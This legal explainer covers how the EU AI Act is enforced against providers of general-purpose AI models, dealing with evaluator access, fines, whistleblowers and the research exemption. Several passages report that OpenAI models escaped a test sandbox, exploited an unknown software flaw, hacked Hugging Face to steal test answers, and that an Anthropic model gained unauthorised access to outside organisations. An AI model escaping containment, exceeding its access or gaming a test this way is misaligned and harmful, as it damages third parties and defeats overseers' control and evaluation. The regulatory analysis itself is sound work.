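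But the engineer is protected only when reporting a suspected breach of law. Ignoring the test could breach Article 55's duty to assess risks, whereas failing to follow a detail of the voluntary Code might not break any law. The public-interest exception in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive also covers misconduct that is not illegal, but it would not protect the engineer from dismissal.

The Code adds little firm protection. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and lists as one example not retaliating against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to authorities. This example applies even if no law has been broken, but signatories may promote that culture in other ways instead.

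### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what staff may tell an evaluator. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

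The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The public accounts do not establish what information the researchers shared or which rules applied to it, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

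The agreements that OpenAI announced five weeks later set clearer rules for such conversations. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive discussion. However, an employee with a complaint about the company may not want it involved.

EU whistleblower law may not cover the dismissals. National laws based on the directive would not normally govern a job outside the EU, even if the employer sells its models in the EU. METR is a private organisation, not an authority, so telling it something does not count as an external report under the directive. It could count as an internal report only if OpenAI had made METR part of its reporting channel. Even then, the researchers would need to have reasonably believed they were reporting a breach of EU law, and a disagreement about a model's safety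 might not qualify.

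## What happens to a provider that refuses access or falls short?

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to a model and require it to take the model off the EU market. Both powers come from the AI Act, so they apply whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The Commission appears not to have fined any model provider by early December 2026, but it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

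### From dialogue to court

A case that went all the way would normally pass through these stages:

1. The AI Office raises its concerns in a technical compliance dialogue, the informal method that the European Commission prefers to try first.
2. The Commission requests documents or information under Article 91.
3. It requests access to the model under Article 92.
4. It requests measures under Article 93, which can go as far as withdrawal from the market.
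5. It opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings.
6. The provider has at least 21 days to reply.
7. The Commission adopts a decision, which may impose a fine.
8. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

The Commission can skip some of these stages. Under Article 5(2) of its Implementing Regulation, it can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. It also does not have to request measures before it imposes a fine. But it must send the provider preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond before fining it.

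A provider that says little in an informal dialogue does not break any rule. An information request is more serious because it sets a deadline and must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

The provider must answer the preliminary findings in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, and the Regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

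Suppose the Commission orders a provider to open access to a model by Monday 15 March 2027, and the provider refuses. The Commission opens proceedings in April and sends its preliminary findings on Tuesday 1 June. The provider's time to reply starts on the next working day, so the earliest deadline the Commission could set is 22 June. Neither the Act nor the Regulation sets a deadline for the Commission's decision after that.

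A fine could take a long time. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent, and none of the Commission's early proceedings under that law led to a fine in the first year. The Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them later, for example if that decision relied on misleading information or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

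### Measures up to withdrawal

Article 93 is binding law. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
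- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" makes this sound voluntary, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The first item does not mention Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk. If a provider released such a model without adequate tests, the Commission apparently could not use that item to require them. It could still fine the provider for breaching Article 55, test the model itself, or restrict the model's availability. The recital reproduced by Springlex describes requests for measures as a way to enforce "the obligations" generally, but a recital cannot extend the scope of an article.

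The second item depends on an evaluation, so a provider might refuse access to avoid new safeguards. The Commission could still test the version that ordinary customers use, or restrict the model under the third item, which does not require an evaluation. A refusal could even strengthen the case for a restriction, because the Commission could not check the provider's claim that the model was safe.

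A company that hosts its own model can comply with a request to withdraw it by cutting off customers in the EU, but no company can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, adapted as necessary. The Commission must therefore give reasons for a measure and allow the provider at least ten working days to comment beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent.

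The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company whose agent escaped from a test might promise to disconnect its test environments from the internet. A promise to give outside evaluators four weeks with every new model would be less certain to qualify, because testing does not itself reduce risk.

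Christoph compares these commitments to settlements in competition law and thinks they could achieve a lot without years of litigation. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

### Urgent cases

The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available on the market, before it opens proceedings. Under Article 5(3), the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach even though the investigation is unfinished.

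If a provider refused access to a model that criminals were using to attack hospitals, both conditions might be met. The attacks would make the case urgent, and the refusal would be a fairly clear breach. A refusal without evidence of urgent danger would not meet both.

The Regulation does not specify how long an interim measure can last. It is also unclear how the Commission would punish a provider that ignored one, because the Act's list of grounds for fines does not mention interim measures. The Commission could fine the provider for the underlying infringement, or argue that an interim ban was also a measure under Article 93. The provider would probably argue, as CCIA Europe did during the consultation, that the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself a power the Act does not contain.

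### How large can a fine be?

Under Article 101(1), the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

1. infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
2. failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
3. failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
4. failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

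According to the consolidated text published by the European Commission, all four carry a maximum fine of 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that refuse access or fail to answer information requests. That is a mistake. The figures probably come from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies. The difference is large for a big company:

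| | Turnover of €40 billion | Turnover of €200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | €1.2 billion | €6 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| **Actual ceiling** | **€1.2 billion** | **€15 million** |
| Ceiling under the mistaken reading | €400 million | €7.5 million |

The maximum fine is the fixed €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. For the smaller company in the table, that is 7.5% of turnover. Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule for model providers. A start-up with almost no revenue could therefore in theory be fined €15 million.

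In practice, the fine should be much smaller than the maximum, because it has to be proportionate. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A provider that opened access three days late because of a technical fault should pay far less than one that refused for a year to hide a dangerous result.

A large company might prefer paying a single fine to giving evaluators access to its model. Regulators often respond to this with periodic penalty payments, which increase with each day that a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rules on setting the amount, but it neither expressly allows the Commission to impose them nor gives a daily rate. The Commission would take less legal risk by imposing a second fine for continued refusal or restricting the model's availability.

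A provider can appeal a fine to the General Court. It can then appeal that court's decision to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

### How long does the Commission have?

Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Requests for information or access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court.

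If the provider in the earlier example opened access on 1 September 2027, the Commission would have until about September 2032 to fine it for the delay. If the Commission requested documents about the case in March 2030, the period would restart and run until March 2035. Further requests could extend it to September 2037 at the latest, unless the case went to court.

Article 11 gives the Commission another five years to collect a fine, starting when the decision becomes final. Attempts to enforce payment restart this period, and it pauses while the provider has been given time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement.

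### The first information requests

Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in August 2026. The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. The Code had 21 full signatories and one partial signatory in September, so at least nine of the recipients had probably not signed it.

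The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Executive Vice-President Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A request therefore did not mean that the Commission suspected a company of a breach.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts that Virkkunen later gave the scientific panel more detail about the requests to providers of the most advanced models. On external evaluation, the Commission asked what access evaluators get and how companies follow up on their recommendations. These questions concern central commitments in the Code, but the Commission asked them under Article 91, so a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

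### OpenAI and Anthropic

The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. According to The Next Web, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

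Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

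On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. According to Stanciuc's summary two days later, the proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Opening them would not mean that the Commission had found a breach, and either company could still avoid a fine by showing that it had complied or that the Act did not cover the incident.

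### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The dispute is mainly about Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or goes into use (as quoted by Mishcon de Reya). Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but it is less relevant here because OpenAI and Anthropic develop models to sell.

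The wording of Article 2(8) gives the companies a strong argument. It excludes "any" testing before release, with no exception for tests that go wrong, and both incidents happened during testing. According to Recital 25, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the exclusion also covers research aimed at making a product. Article 2(8) still requires companies to follow other applicable EU law while they develop a model, so the victims of an escaped agent could rely on laws on computer crime or data protection even if the AI Act did not apply.

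The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. One could argue that this exception applies when an agent breaks into a working company's servers, because the agent is then clearly acting outside the laboratory. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, which describes a planned trial with real users much better than an accident.

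The exclusion applies only before a model is on the market. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so the Commission's position is stronger if that release made Sol available in the EU before it escaped. OpenAI might answer that the version in the test was new. The Commission could then point to its guidelines, which treat versions from the same large pre-training run as one model, though the guidelines do not bind the courts. It is unclear from the public accounts which versions took part in the test or when each reached the EU market.

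Internal use might also end the exemption. Apollo Research argues that the Act begins to apply once a company deploys an AI system, even if only its own staff use it. On this view, Article 2(8) exempts the training and experiments before any deployment. If employees were already using one of the models for ordinary work, the exemption might no longer have applied. Apollo Research accepts that there is some uncertainty. One difficulty is that the Act defines "putting into service" for AI systems, not for general-purpose models.

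The Commission could also rely on a company's duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce risks from a model's development. The escape would then be evidence about the company's risk management, whether or not it was itself a breach. If a company tests an unreleased model in the same kind of sandbox that it uses for a model already on sale, an escape by the unreleased model would suggest that the company had also misjudged the risks of the released one. The Commission could reasonably ask about the escape under Article 91, because it needs the answer to assess whether the company complies with the Act for the released model.

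This seems the safest basis for the October requests, but it would be a weaker one for a fine, because the Commission would still have to prove a failure concerning a model that the Act covers. If an entirely new model had escaped before anyone used it outside testing, the companies would probably have the better argument.

Officials and outside experts disagree about whether the law needs to change. EU tech chief Virkkunen says existing rules can deal with rogue AI systems (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). In September, MLex (2026) reported that the incidents had led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the Act should be updated to cover models still in testing. An amendment would be the clearest solution, but it would not normally apply to past incidents.

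### What if a company breaks only the Code?

The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code. Article 101 refers to infringements of the Act, and the Code is voluntary. The consequences therefore depend on which rule the company has broken:

| What the provider does | Rule it breaks | Is this enough for a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives outside evaluators three days without a good reason | Code, Appendix 3.4 | No |
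| Suspends a researcher for publishing a jailbreak | Code, Measure 3.5 | No |
| Releases a model with systemic risk without adequate evaluation | Act, Article 55 | Yes |
| Misstates the length of an outside test in reply to an information request | Act, Article 91 | Yes |
| Refuses to let the Commission's experts use the model | Act, Article 92 | Yes |
| Keeps selling a model after a request to withdraw it | Act, Article 93 | Yes |

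The last four can lead to a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

A breach of the Code can still lead to a fine indirectly. A signatory that gave evaluators only three days with the model could no longer cite that part of the Code as evidence that it complied with Article 55. It would have to show that its evaluation was still adequate, perhaps because its own staff had tested the model for two months. If it could not, the Commission could fine it for breaching the Act.

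It is less clear whether a provider can be fined for a false statement in a Model Report. The second ground for a fine mentions misleading information, but it appears to concern replies to formal requests, whereas a signatory submits its Model Report under the Code. The Commission can remove the doubt by requesting the same information under Article 91. If the provider repeats the false statement in its reply, it clearly risks a fine.

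Non-signatories have no commitments under the Code, but the Commission has told them to expect more scrutiny than signatories. Christoph argues that unless the Commission visibly acts on this, it won't encourage companies such as Meta to sign. The August requests went to both signatories and non-signatories, so they are weak evidence that the Commission is doing so.

Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission has said that it may reduce fines for commitments that signatories have carried out, but the Act does not specify what should happen when they break them. A broken commitment could count against a signatory. For example, a company that promised in writing to give evaluators adequate time and then allowed only three days would find it hard to claim that it did not know this might be too short.
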